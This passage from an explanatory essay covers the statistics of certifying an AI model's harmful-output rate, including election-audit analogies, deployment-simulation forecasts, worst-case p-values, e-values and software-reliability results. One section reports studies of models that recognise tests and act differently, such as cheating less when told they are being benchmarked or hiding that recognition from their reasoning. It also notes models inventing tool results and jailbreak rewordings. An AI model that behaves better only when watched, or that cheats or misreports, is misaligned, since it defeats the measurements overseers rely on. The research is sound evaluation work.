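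The binomial calculation also assumes that each output independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Drawing outputs at random from a log makes this description true. When the developer's staff write 3,000 prompts themselves, the only randomness is in the AI model's choice of words. The results then support conclusions about those 3,000 prompts, but extending them to other people's prompts requires assuming that the staff's prompts are like a random sample of those prompts.

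### How election audits use a p-value

Several American states, beginning with Colorado in 2017, check election results with the *risk-limiting audit*, a design-based test that Stark developed. The hypothesis tested is that the announced winner did not win. Officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand. They confirm the result if the p-value falls to a set limit, such as 5%. Otherwise they keep drawing, if necessary until they have counted every ballot and know the true winner. If the announced result is wrong, the audit therefore has at most a 5% chance of confirming it.

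In one version, for a race between two candidates, officials keep a running score that starts at 1. Suppose the announced winner has 55% of the vote. Each ballot for that candidate multiplies the score by 0.55/0.5 = 1.1, and each ballot for the other multiplies it by 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. The officials confirm the result when the score reaches 20. If the race was a tie, each ballot leaves the score unchanged on average, since (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the announced winner actually lost, the chance is even lower. Officials can check the score after every ballot without raising this risk. When the announced share is correct, they need about 600 ballots on average, whether the electorate is a large town or a whole state.

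The audit requires officials to keep every ballot safe, draw ballots at random and read them correctly, and observers can watch them do all of this. It doesn't depend on any theory of how people vote or why counting machines go wrong. A developer who samples from a log similarly needs a complete log, a random draw and an accurate judge.

### What a log leaves out

OpenAI has done something close to a log-based certification. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5. They searched about 700,000 of these, held with GPT-5.4 over two weeks in March 2026, for new types of misbehaviour. A type that affects 2.86 in 100,000 responses would appear about 20 times in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. The researchers assumed that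 there were at most ten new types and that their automated audit would notice any that appeared at least ten times. Under those assumptions, the chance of missing any type that affects at least 2.86 in 100,000 responses is at most 5%.

The audit found no new type of misbehaviour. The weak point is the assumption that the audit was sensitive enough to find one, because the evidence for this is that it would have caught a single earlier misbehaviour that was fairly common.

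Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, access through other companies' software, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so their conclusions cover only the remaining traffic. If people are more likely to get harmful help in temporary chats, sampling more of the other conversations would not reveal it.

A certificate for one version of a model also does not carry over to the next. GPT-5.2 misstated what a tool had done or invented its results in 65 of every 100,000 responses, and GPT-5.4 did so in 207. A certificate that this rate was below 1 in 1,000 would therefore have been true of GPT-5.2 but false of GPT-5.4. For the median category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more within a version's deployment than between one version and the next. Not all of that variation came from users, because OpenAI was also changing the models'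 standing instructions during that time.

### When real use includes something the test did not

Before release, there is no log of the new AI model's use, so the developer has to take the test prompts from somewhere else. Let ε be the share of deployed use that is unlike anything in the test, and let the *tested rate* be the AI model's true harmful-output rate on the uses that the test does represent. The test provides no limit on the rate in the remaining share, where it could be as high as 100%. The deployed rate can therefore be as high as

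(1 − ε) × tested rate + ε

An AI model that never produces harmful output in the tested uses and always does in the others will pass a test of any size. If ε is 0.001 or more, the model's deployed rate is at or above the threshold, so it is certain to be falsely certified.

If ε is smaller than the threshold, the developer can still certify the AI model by testing against a stricter threshold. The deployed rate can reach 0.001 only if the tested rate is at least (0.001 − ε)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.0005, this is about 0.0005, so the p-value for 3,000 clean outputs is 0.22.

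| Share of deployed use unlike the test (ε) | p-value for 3,000 clean outputs | Clean outputs needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.067 | 3,327 |
| 5 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 5,987 |
| 9 in 10,000 | 0.74 | 29,929 |
| 10 in 10,000 or more | 1 | No number is enough |

Omitting real requests from the test can affect the p-value much more than including irrelevant prompts. If 1% of the test prompts are irrelevant, the p-value rises only to 0.051, as the earlier calculation for contaminated samples showed, but it can be 1 if the test omits 1% of real requests.

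These are worst cases, because an AI model is unlikely to do harm in every unfamiliar use. The unfamiliar uses' contribution to the deployed rate is their share of use multiplied by their harmful-output rate. Even when both are small, this can be enough to reach the threshold. If a new feature accounts for 2% of use and 5% of its outputs are harmful, the feature alone produces 1 harmful output per 1,000 overall.

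The developer also has no direct way to measure ε before release. To show at the 0.05 level that fewer than 1 in 2,000 deployed requests are of a new kind, someone would have to examine 5,990 random requests from the deployment and find none of a new kind. The developer could use an earlier version's log instead, but people may ask a more capable model for things they never asked its predecessor.

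### How well pre-release tests have predicted real rates

Stark accepts that a statistical model used only for prediction doesn't have to resemble reality, provided its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose. Developers can defend a pre-release test on the same grounds if they compare its predictions with results after release.

Williams and colleagues made this comparison. Their method, *deployment simulation*, takes a random sample of recent conversations with the previous AI model and cuts each off after a user message. The new AI model then writes the next response, and a language model grades it. The forecast is the share of responses graded as misbehaviour. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new AI model.

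The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They improved the method after the release, but finalised the forecasts before any of them looked at the measured rates. The table shows eight of the 20, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | Forecast | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
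| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using web search as a calculator | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Across three releases, the forecasts correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most were within a factor of two to five. That accuracy is useful for planning but much less reassuring for a certificate, where the dangerous errors are forecasts that are too low. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low, including 8 of the 11 for disallowed content, and the worst was too low by a factor of 21.

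The row for sexual content shows how this can lead to a false certificate. The forecast is below 1 in 1,000, but the measured rate is above 1 in 1,000. A developer with about 430,000 simulated responses and the same share of violations could have rejected the test hypothesis at the 0.05 level, and the certificate would have been false according to the grader's own labels.

Overall, the simulation worked about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. It was more useful for the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, beating that assumption on eight of them.

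Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because making a simulation more realistic is easier than predicting what users will ask. But the finding comes from successive versions of one product, and the researchers warn against assuming it holds for an AI model with substantially new abilities.

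OpenAI also tests AI models on difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, results on these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, against 92% for the simulation. None of the four AI models produced any extremist content on the difficult prompts, yet the measured rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Producing no harmful content on difficult prompts therefore does not guarantee an equally low rate in real use.

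Outside auditors rarely have access to recent conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Five newer OpenAI models wrote new responses to about 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11.

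The errors were far larger for six kinds of misbehaviour that mostly arise when an AI model uses tools or carries out long tasks. Few WildChat conversations resemble such work. In about two-thirds of the sample, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3% of the conversations consisted of a single greeting. An auditor who used WildChat to certify a coding agent would leave most of what the agent does untested.

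### AI models that recognise a test

Even perfectly representative prompts are not enough to certify the harmful-output rate in deployed use if the AI model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or a test. In every group of standard tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a typical test name made many of the tests recognisable.

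Recognising a test weakens a certificate only if it changes the AI model's harmful-output rate, and the evidence on how much it does is mixed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

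This was a quick experiment on one environment, and cheating at a task is not the same as producing harmful content. But suppose an AI model's harmful-output rate fell in the same proportion during tests. A model with a deployed rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then have a test rate of about 1 in 4,900, and a 54% chance of producing 3,000 clean outputs. As with a judge that misses harm, a larger test with a higher pass mark would make a false certificate more likely.

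Test awareness can also make an AI model more willing to do harm. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* located internal signals of test awareness in several AI models and strengthened or weakened them. In realistic scenarios, weakening the signal in Qwen3 raised the share of harmful tasks it carried out from 20% to 42%, but strengthening the signal in QwQ, a related model, raised the share from 36% to 56%. An AI model may comply more readily if it concludes that the situation is staged and nobody can get hurt.

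An AI model's compliance also seems to depend on the purpose it infers for a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning treated them as a test of its abilities than as a test of its limits. A developer therefore can't assume that test recognition always makes the measured rate too low, or correct for it with one standard adjustment.

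An adjustment would not stay valid for long either. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk by the testing organisation Apollo Research, the share of cases where an experimental AI model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two versions of an open AI model that differ only in about three extra weeks of training. The later version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often.

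Developers can look for such remarks in an AI model's written reasoning, but finding none proves little. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that in all six open models it studied, a simple classifier applied to the internal activations distinguished test prompts from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign that the model suspected a test, and the internal signal barely helped predict which responses contained one.

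In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained AI models to add a certain kind of annotation to code more often in tests than in real use, then removed every detectable mention of testing from the models' reasoning. The difference in behaviour remained, at 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 in a smaller one. The experiment shows that a model can recognise a test and behave differently without saying so, but it doesn't show how often ordinary models do this, because the researchers trained the difference in deliberately.

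In its documentation of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model can largely tell tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's published figures leave the effect unclear for the more capable Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much, so nobody can convert the 43% into a correction to a harmful-output rate.

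Using real conversations as test prompts reduces the problem. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. In standard alignment tests, it was at least 67 times as likely as in real use to state in its reasoning that it was being tested. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that rewriting test prompts to be more realistic reduced the model's internal signs of suspicion.

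### Bounding and reweighting a shift in use

A developer doesn't have to give up whenever test prompts and real use differ. If every kind of request in real use also appears in the test, and none is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test, then

deployed rate ≤ *w* × tested rate

This holds because each kind of request contributes at most *w* times as much harm in use as in the test. With *w* = 2, the developer tests against a threshold of 1 in 2,000 and needs 5,990 clean outputs.

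Knowing the actual shares allows a more precise calculation. In the earlier example of a test set sorted by topic, 280 of the 3,000 prompts concerned law. Suppose legal questions grow to 20% of use after release. In the worst case, all harmful outputs come from legal questions, so an AI model at the threshold has a harmful-output rate of 1 in 200 on them. The chance that all 280 legal outputs are clean is 0.995²⁸⁰ = 0.25, which is too high to justify the certificate. The certificate would be justified with 598 clean legal outputs, provided the other topics keep their relative shares and the prompts within each topic are a random sample of real ones.

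Engineers who test self-driving cars deliberately use reweighting. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a test that estimates the crash rate in natural traffic using importance sampling, the method Angell and colleagues applied to language models. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures of AI models, which would take too many ordinary conversations to find.

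Both approaches need information that the clean outputs can't supply. The developer has to know how common each kind of request will be in use, or at least have a credible upper limit. The test has to include every kind, because weighting can't make up for requests that were never tested. Within each kind, the AI model must be as likely to do harm in the test as in use. This fails if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, or if the test's "legal questions" are textbook exercises but the real ones come from desperate tenants.

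Past forecasting errors give a rougher limit on how far the deployed rate might exceed the tested rate. If it were never more than 2.5 times the tested rate, as in the OpenAI comparison once the simulation's own faults are excluded, the developer would need 7,488 clean outputs. Allowing for the factor of 21 that the researchers observed would require about 63,000. Either number is feasible for a company that can generate outputs automatically, but the factor comes from three releases of one product, and a fourth could exceed it.

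### People who search for failures

The discussion so far concerns ordinary users, who send requests for reasons of their own. An attacker who wants a harmful output tries new prompts when others fail, keeps the ones that work and may publish them. The mix of prompts then depends on the AI model's weaknesses and on the attacker's skill, time and budget, so there is no fixed population of attacks to sample from and no single harmful-output rate under attack.

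The measured rate therefore depends on the choice of prompts. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of OpenAI's difficult prompts, compared with 0.039% of real responses, a ratio of almost 150. A determined attacker would achieve a rate different from both, because the difficult prompts had worked on earlier AI models, while an attacker would look for prompts that work on this one.

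A limit of the form *w* × tested rate doesn't help against an attacker, who can take a prompt that had almost no chance of appearing in the test and send it thousands of times. Harmless-looking changes can produce such a prompt. Angell and colleagues found that simple rewording raised one request's harmful-output rate from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Suppose an AI model is correctly certified and has a rate of 1 in 10,000 in ordinary use. If a prompt that works 28% of the time spreads online until it makes up 0.4% of all requests, the overall rate rises to about 12 in 10,000.

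Adversarial testing is therefore closer to a search than to a measurement. A report that testers found no serious failure has no p-value, but it is informative if readers know who searched, for how long and with what access.

A developer who wants a p-value for attacks on the AI model can treat each attacker as a single trial. Suppose 299 testers, drawn at random from a stated group, each spend ten hours attacking the model independently, and none succeeds. The developer can then claim at the 0.05 level that fewer than 1% of that group would succeed in ten hours. The claim would not cover attackers who have a month or who build on what the 299 testers learned.

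## Building a claim that allows for its own assumptions

Few of the assumptions behind the p-value of 0.0497 are exactly true, but a developer can often put a limit on how wrong each one is. For example, the developer can assume that the judge catches at least 80% of harmful outputs, rather than that it is perfect. The developer then calculates the p-value for the worst case within those limits and states the limits in the certificate. This method requires more test outputs, and it works only for assumptions that somebody can credibly set a limit for.

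### The worst-case p-value

The *worst-case p-value* is the largest p-value under any statistical model that the evaluator is unwilling to rule out. If *M* is the set of all such statistical models in which the harmful-output rate is at or above the threshold, then

*p*(worst case) = max over all *P* in *M* of *P*(a result at least as extreme as the one observed)

If one of the statistical models in *M* is correct, a developer who certifies only when this number is 0.05 or less will issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time. The binomial test already treats the harmful-output rate this way.

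An evaluator who rules out nothing always gets a worst-case p-value of 1, because *M* then includes a judge that never flags anything. So the evaluator needs evidence from outside the test to limit how large the judge's errors could be. If that evidence is itself a sample, the limit may be wrong. Suppose the procedure that sets the limit fails with probability at most β. The evaluator then takes the largest p-value within the limit and adds β. The sum is a valid p-value, because a false certificate requires either a wrong limit or an improbable test result when the limit is correct.

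### A worked example

A developer wants to certify a harmful-output rate below 1 in 1,000 at the 0.05 level, and draws prompts at random with one output for each, so the labels are independent however much the prompts differ. The developer allows for two departures from the ideal test:

- Up to 0.0002 of deployed use (1 in 5,000) may be unlike anything in the test.
- The judge may miss harm. In a separate check it caught all of 17 representative harmful outputs. A judge that catches only 80% would do this 0.8¹⁷ = 2.3% of the time, so the developer can be 97.5% confident that this judge catches at least 80%. (With 16 outputs the figure would be 2.8%, which is too high.)

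The developer divides the 5% equally, with 2.5% for the chance that the judge is worse than it looked and 2.5% for the chance of a lucky sample. In the worst case, every unfamiliar use leads to harm. An AI model exactly at the threshold then has a harmful-output rate of (0.001 − 0.0002)/0.9998 = 0.00080 on the uses that the test represents. The judge flags at least 80% of that harm, or 0.00064 of all outputs. The developer therefore needs a sample size *n* with

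(1 − 0.00064)ⁿ ≤ 0.025

which gives about 5,760 outputs, none of them flagged. The table adds the allowances one at a time.

| Allowance | Unflagged outputs needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2,995 |
| 0.0002 of deployed use is unlike the test | 3,743 |
| The judge also catches only 80% of harm | 4,679 |
| The judge may also be worse than 80%, with a 2.5% chance | 5,761 |

With the original 3,000 outputs, the worst-case p-value would be 0.147 + 0.025 = 0.17. The larger sample makes it harder for a good AI model to pass. A model with a harmful-output rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 56% chance of producing no harmful outputs in 5,761, compared with 74% in 3,000.

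The equal split is simple, but it requires more outputs than necessary. If the developer reserves 1% for the judge and 4% for the sample, the limit on the judge falls to 76%, but 5,273 outputs are enough. The developer has to choose the split before seeing any results.

Adding the two risks is also cautious. If the plan requires the judge to catch all 17 outputs, a bad judge can cause a false certificate only if it passes the check by luck and, separately, the sample comes out clean by luck. Multiplying the two probabilities shows that 3,743 clean outputs would keep the overall risk at 5%. But this lower number suits a judge that the developer checks and uses once. If the developer relies on the same check for a series of AI models, one lucky check affects them all, so the separate limits are safer.

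### Which inputs rest on data

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| The prompts are a random draw, with one output each | Records of the draw |
| The judge caught 17 of 17 harmful outputs | Data |
| Those 17 resemble the harm that this AI model would do | Argument |
| At most 0.0002 of deployed use is unlike the test | Argument |
| The AI model behaves in use as it does in the test | Argument |

As before, a run without flags needs no allowance for the judge's false alarms.

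The inputs supported by argument rather than data matter most. If the share of deployed use that is unlike the test is 0.0005 rather than 0.0002, the developer needs to test 9,216 outputs instead of 5,761. To confirm the 0.0002 limit after release, the developer would have to sample 14,978 requests at random and find none unlike those in the test.

The developer can claim that the harmful-output rate is below 1 in 1,000 (p ≤ 0.05), provided that at most 1 in 5,000 uses is unlike the test, the 17 harmful outputs are typical of this AI model's failures, and the model behaves in use as it did in the test. A reader who thinks 1 in 5,000 is too optimistic can redo the calculation with another number.

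### Ten candidates and repeated attempts

The worst-case p-value assumes that the developer runs one planned test. Suppose instead that a developer tests ten candidate AI models, all exactly at the threshold, on 3,000 outputs each. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%. If the developer releases a candidate that passed and doesn't mention the other nine, the public sees a p-value of 0.0497 and can't tell that it was the best of ten. Stark lists unreported hunting for small p-values among the common misuses of p-values.

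The developer can keep the overall risk at 5% by testing each candidate at the 0.005 level, which takes 5,296 clean outputs. This correction is necessary because only one candidate has to pass. The developer who wanted to certify 12 hazard categories didn't need it, because every category had to pass.

Retesting after a fix raises the same problem. Suppose the judge finds a harmful output, and the developer retrains the AI model and retests it on the same 3,000 prompts. A clean result is then weak evidence about other prompts, because the developer has just corrected the known failure. *CELEUS* (2026), which sets out a method for evaluating language models, therefore requires the developer to stop changing the AI model before drawing the test pool. Even with fresh prompts, each test is another chance to pass by luck. If the fixes achieve nothing and the AI model's harmful-output rate stays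 at the threshold, it has a 22.5% chance of passing at least one of five tests.

The developer can plan for this by dividing the 5% among the tests, for example by allowing 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half as much again for each later one. The total never exceeds 5%, however many tests there are. The first test then needs 3,688 clean outputs, and each later one needs about 693 more than the last.

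The developer can't count clean outputs from before the fix as evidence about the fixed model, because the fix may have created new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) make this point about conventional software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time without a failure.

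*Pre-registration* makes such practices visible. Before testing, the developer publicly specifies the model version, the prompt source, the judge, the number of outputs, the pass mark and the number of attempts allowed. If the register also includes failed tests, outsiders can count the attempts. But a developer can follow a registered plan exactly and still use a judge that misses half of all harmful outputs.

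### Stopping when the result looks good

A developer may also watch the p-value during the test and stop as soon as it reaches 0.05. Like extending the sample after one harmful output, this gives an AI model at the threshold extra chances to pass. Its chance of passing rises from 5% to 13% by about 10,500 outputs and keeps rising slowly after that. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks a p-value continuously is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Stopping early because the AI model has already failed is harmless, since stopping then can't produce a certificate.

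*Anytime-valid* methods allow the developer to stop at any point. They replace the p-value with an *e-value*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The running score in election audits is an example. For a safety test, suppose the score starts at 1 and the developer bets that the harmful-output rate is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. Each clean output multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999 = 1.0008, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the score stays the same on average:

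0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2 = 1

At higher rates, the score shrinks on average. As in the audits, the developer can therefore issue the certificate as soon as the score reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of issuing a false one.

| Harmful outputs found | Outputs needed with a sample size fixed in advance | Outputs needed with the e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,743 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,755 |
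| 2 | 6,294 | 7,766 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 9,778 |

The e-value needs about a quarter more outputs, but the developer no longer has to choose a row of the table before the test. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes this freedom as closer to real research, in which people decide whether to continue as they go.

The choice of method can matter far more than that quarter. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an anytime-valid bound that suits failure rates of any size. With that bound, certifying a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3.4 million clean outputs.

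E-values rest on nearly the same background assumptions as p-values. *Chance-Constrained Inference*, for instance, gives a bound that requires independent outputs from an unchanging distribution. If such assumptions are wrong, continuing to sample can make a false certificate more likely. Suppose the judge misses 60% of harmful outputs. The score for an AI model exactly at the threshold then drifts upwards, so a developer who keeps sampling is certain to reach 20 eventually and issue a false certificate.

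Testers may also want to choose each prompt based on earlier results. Zhou and colleagues designed e-values for audits that search this way for a *failure mode*, a sufficiently common group of inputs on which the AI system performs below a target. Their method sometimes reaches a conclusion from as few as 20 observations. But they point out that prompts chosen this way can't be used to test average performance, which rules out a claim about the harmful-output rate. If an AI system passes, the auditor can conclude that no failure mode exists only if the search was good enough to find one eventually.

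### Confidence intervals and Bayesian methods

Confidence intervals and Bayesian methods, which critics of p-values often recommend instead, also depend on the background assumptions. Stark notes that some of the proposed alternatives rest on exactly the same assumptions as p-values. The 95% upper bound is an example, since the developer gets it by running the same calculation in reverse. If the judge misses half of all harmful outputs, the bound for an AI model whose true rate is at the threshold falls below that rate 22% of the time instead of 5%.

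A confidence bound does make the effect of the allowances easier to show. With 3,000 clean outputs, the 97.5% bound on the share of flagged outputs is 0.00123. Dividing by 0.8 for the judge and adding 0.0002 for unfamiliar use gives a worst-case upper bound of about 1.7 in 1,000, which readers can compare directly with the threshold.

Bayesian methods start from a prior for the harmful-output rate and update it using the probability of the data, which again depends on assumptions about independence, the judge and the prompts. Their supporters often claim an advantage when testing stops early. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which applies Bayesian stopping rules to language models, the conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended the data collection. It also warns that choosing test items adaptively, or testing a model that changes during the test, can undermine those conclusions.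 *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* reports that Bayes factors, a common Bayesian measure of evidence, are unaffected by the stopping rule only under specific conditions.

The advantage doesn't extend to the rate of false certificates. With a uniform prior, the probability after *n* outputs that the rate is 0.001 or more equals the binomial p-value for the same number of harmful outputs among *n* + 1. A Bayesian developer who stops when this probability reaches 5% therefore stops at almost the same points as one who watches the p-value. An AI model at the threshold again has about a 13% chance of passing by 10,500 outputs.

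Bayesian methods add a way to express doubt about the assumptions themselves. The developer can assign a probability to "the judge works", just as to "the rate is below 1 in 1,000", and update both.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this matters for very small risks. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they give the probability on the condition that their argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

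P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

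For a certificate, let *X* mean that the AI model's harmful-output rate is at or above the threshold. Suppose that, after seeing the results, an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that some background assumption failed badly, and a 50% chance of *X* if it did. The second term is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%. A larger sample can reduce the first term almost to zero, but the 2.5% remains.

Such doubts are hard to quantify, but Ord and colleagues collect some evidence of how often technical work goes wrong. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues suggest assessing an argument's theory, model and calculations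 separately. In a safety test, treating dependent prompts as independent is a fault in the statistical model, and a script that drops flagged outputs from the count is a fault in the calculation.

They also answer two objections. The first is that a flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than calculated. This is true in general, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The second is that the situation is hopeless because doubt can never be eliminated. They reply that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If the evaluator has two independent arguments for the AI model's safety, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and the remaining risk falls from 2.5% to 0.125%. Two tests with the same judge would not be independent.

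### When clean results lower confidence

The 5% in this calculation must be the evaluator's doubt after seeing the results, and a clean result can increase that doubt. Suppose an AI model's harmful-output rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator considers these equally likely. There is also a 5% chance, whatever the rate, that the judge is broken and flags nothing. The table shows how the probabilities change as unflagged outputs accumulate.

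| Unflagged outputs | Probability that the judge is broken | Probability that the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 12% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 15% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 11% |
| 30,000 | 68% | 34% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 50% |

At first, clean outputs are evidence that the AI model is safe. But even the safer AI model would produce about three harmful outputs in 30,000, so a run that long with no flags mainly suggests that the judge is broken. After 100,000 outputs with no flags, the evaluator knows no more about the AI model than at the start.

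Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found the same rise and fall for safety-critical software. They describe a series of tests by two numbers, the probability *x* that a test fails and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of *n* successes in a row is

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*))ⁿ⁻¹

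If λ = *x*, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all *n* of them is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ = 1, every test has the same result as the first, so the probability is 1 − *x* for any *n*. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing every test, even if there are millions.

They use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as being 95% sure that the tests are not positively correlated, and then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least confidence in the system. This method is the Bayesian counterpart of the worst-case p-value. If the assessor has even the slightest doubt about positive correlation, this minimum confidence first rises as successes accumulate, then falls towards zero. Doubts about negative correlation have almost no effect. *Conservative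 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) has since extended the approach to the probability that software will run without failure in future.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a companion paper by Salako and Zhao, describes two exceptions to the decline. One is software that may contain no faults. If the assessor is 70% sure beforehand that it has none and gives positive correlation a 5% chance, confidence plateaus at about 93% instead of falling. Salako and Zhao consider fault-free software plausible for a simple nuclear protection system but not for self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning. The assumption would be equally hard to defend for a chatbot that chooses its words partly at random.

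The other exception is a test with some failures. A few scattered failures among many successes are evidence that the tests aren't all repeating one result, so confidence can eventually grow to certainty. For the same reason, a developer who finds three harmful outputs in 10,000 may have a more convincing case than one who finds none, because those three show that the prompts can provoke harm and that the judge can recognise it. A developer can also test the judge by adding known harmful outputs to the sample and checking that it flags them.

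### What software engineers concluded about very low failure rates

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have used the calculation in the running example for decades. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard example. If a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, we can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The paper states the same two conditions, a perfect "oracle" (its term for the judge) and test cases that represent real operation.

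The problem becomes severe when the required rate is very low. Some aircraft systems, for example, must fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer with no particular prior beliefs sees a system run for some period without failure, they should give it an even chance of running for the same period again. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds to a billion more. A stronger prior would help, but an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours and needs a median time to failure of a million hours has to believe in roughly that figure before testing begins. Classical methods generally give answers within a factor of ten of the Bayesian one, so they don't help either.

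By this reasoning, an observer who has seen 3,000 clean outputs should give even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean. An AI model that answers a million queries a day produces 3,000 outputs in just over four minutes.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because common faults appear early and the rare ones that remain take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that one command and control system had run for 6,380 units of time after 40 failures and repairs, which was 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, it had run for 74,364 units, or 70 times the estimate at that point. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

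Readers have often wrongly credited the paper with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which testing is useless, according to Littlewood and Strigini (2011) in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They call it absurd to claim the same limit for every system. They add that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle now matter more. AI developers are in a similar position because they can generate a million outputs automatically.

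Some engineers deal with the remaining doubt by proving more than they need. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, calculate how much more. Suppose an expert believes, with doubt *x*, that a system's failure rate is below *y*. In the worst case, the rate is exactly *y* if the expert is right and 100% if not, so the probability that the next use fails is at most

*x* + *y* − *xy*

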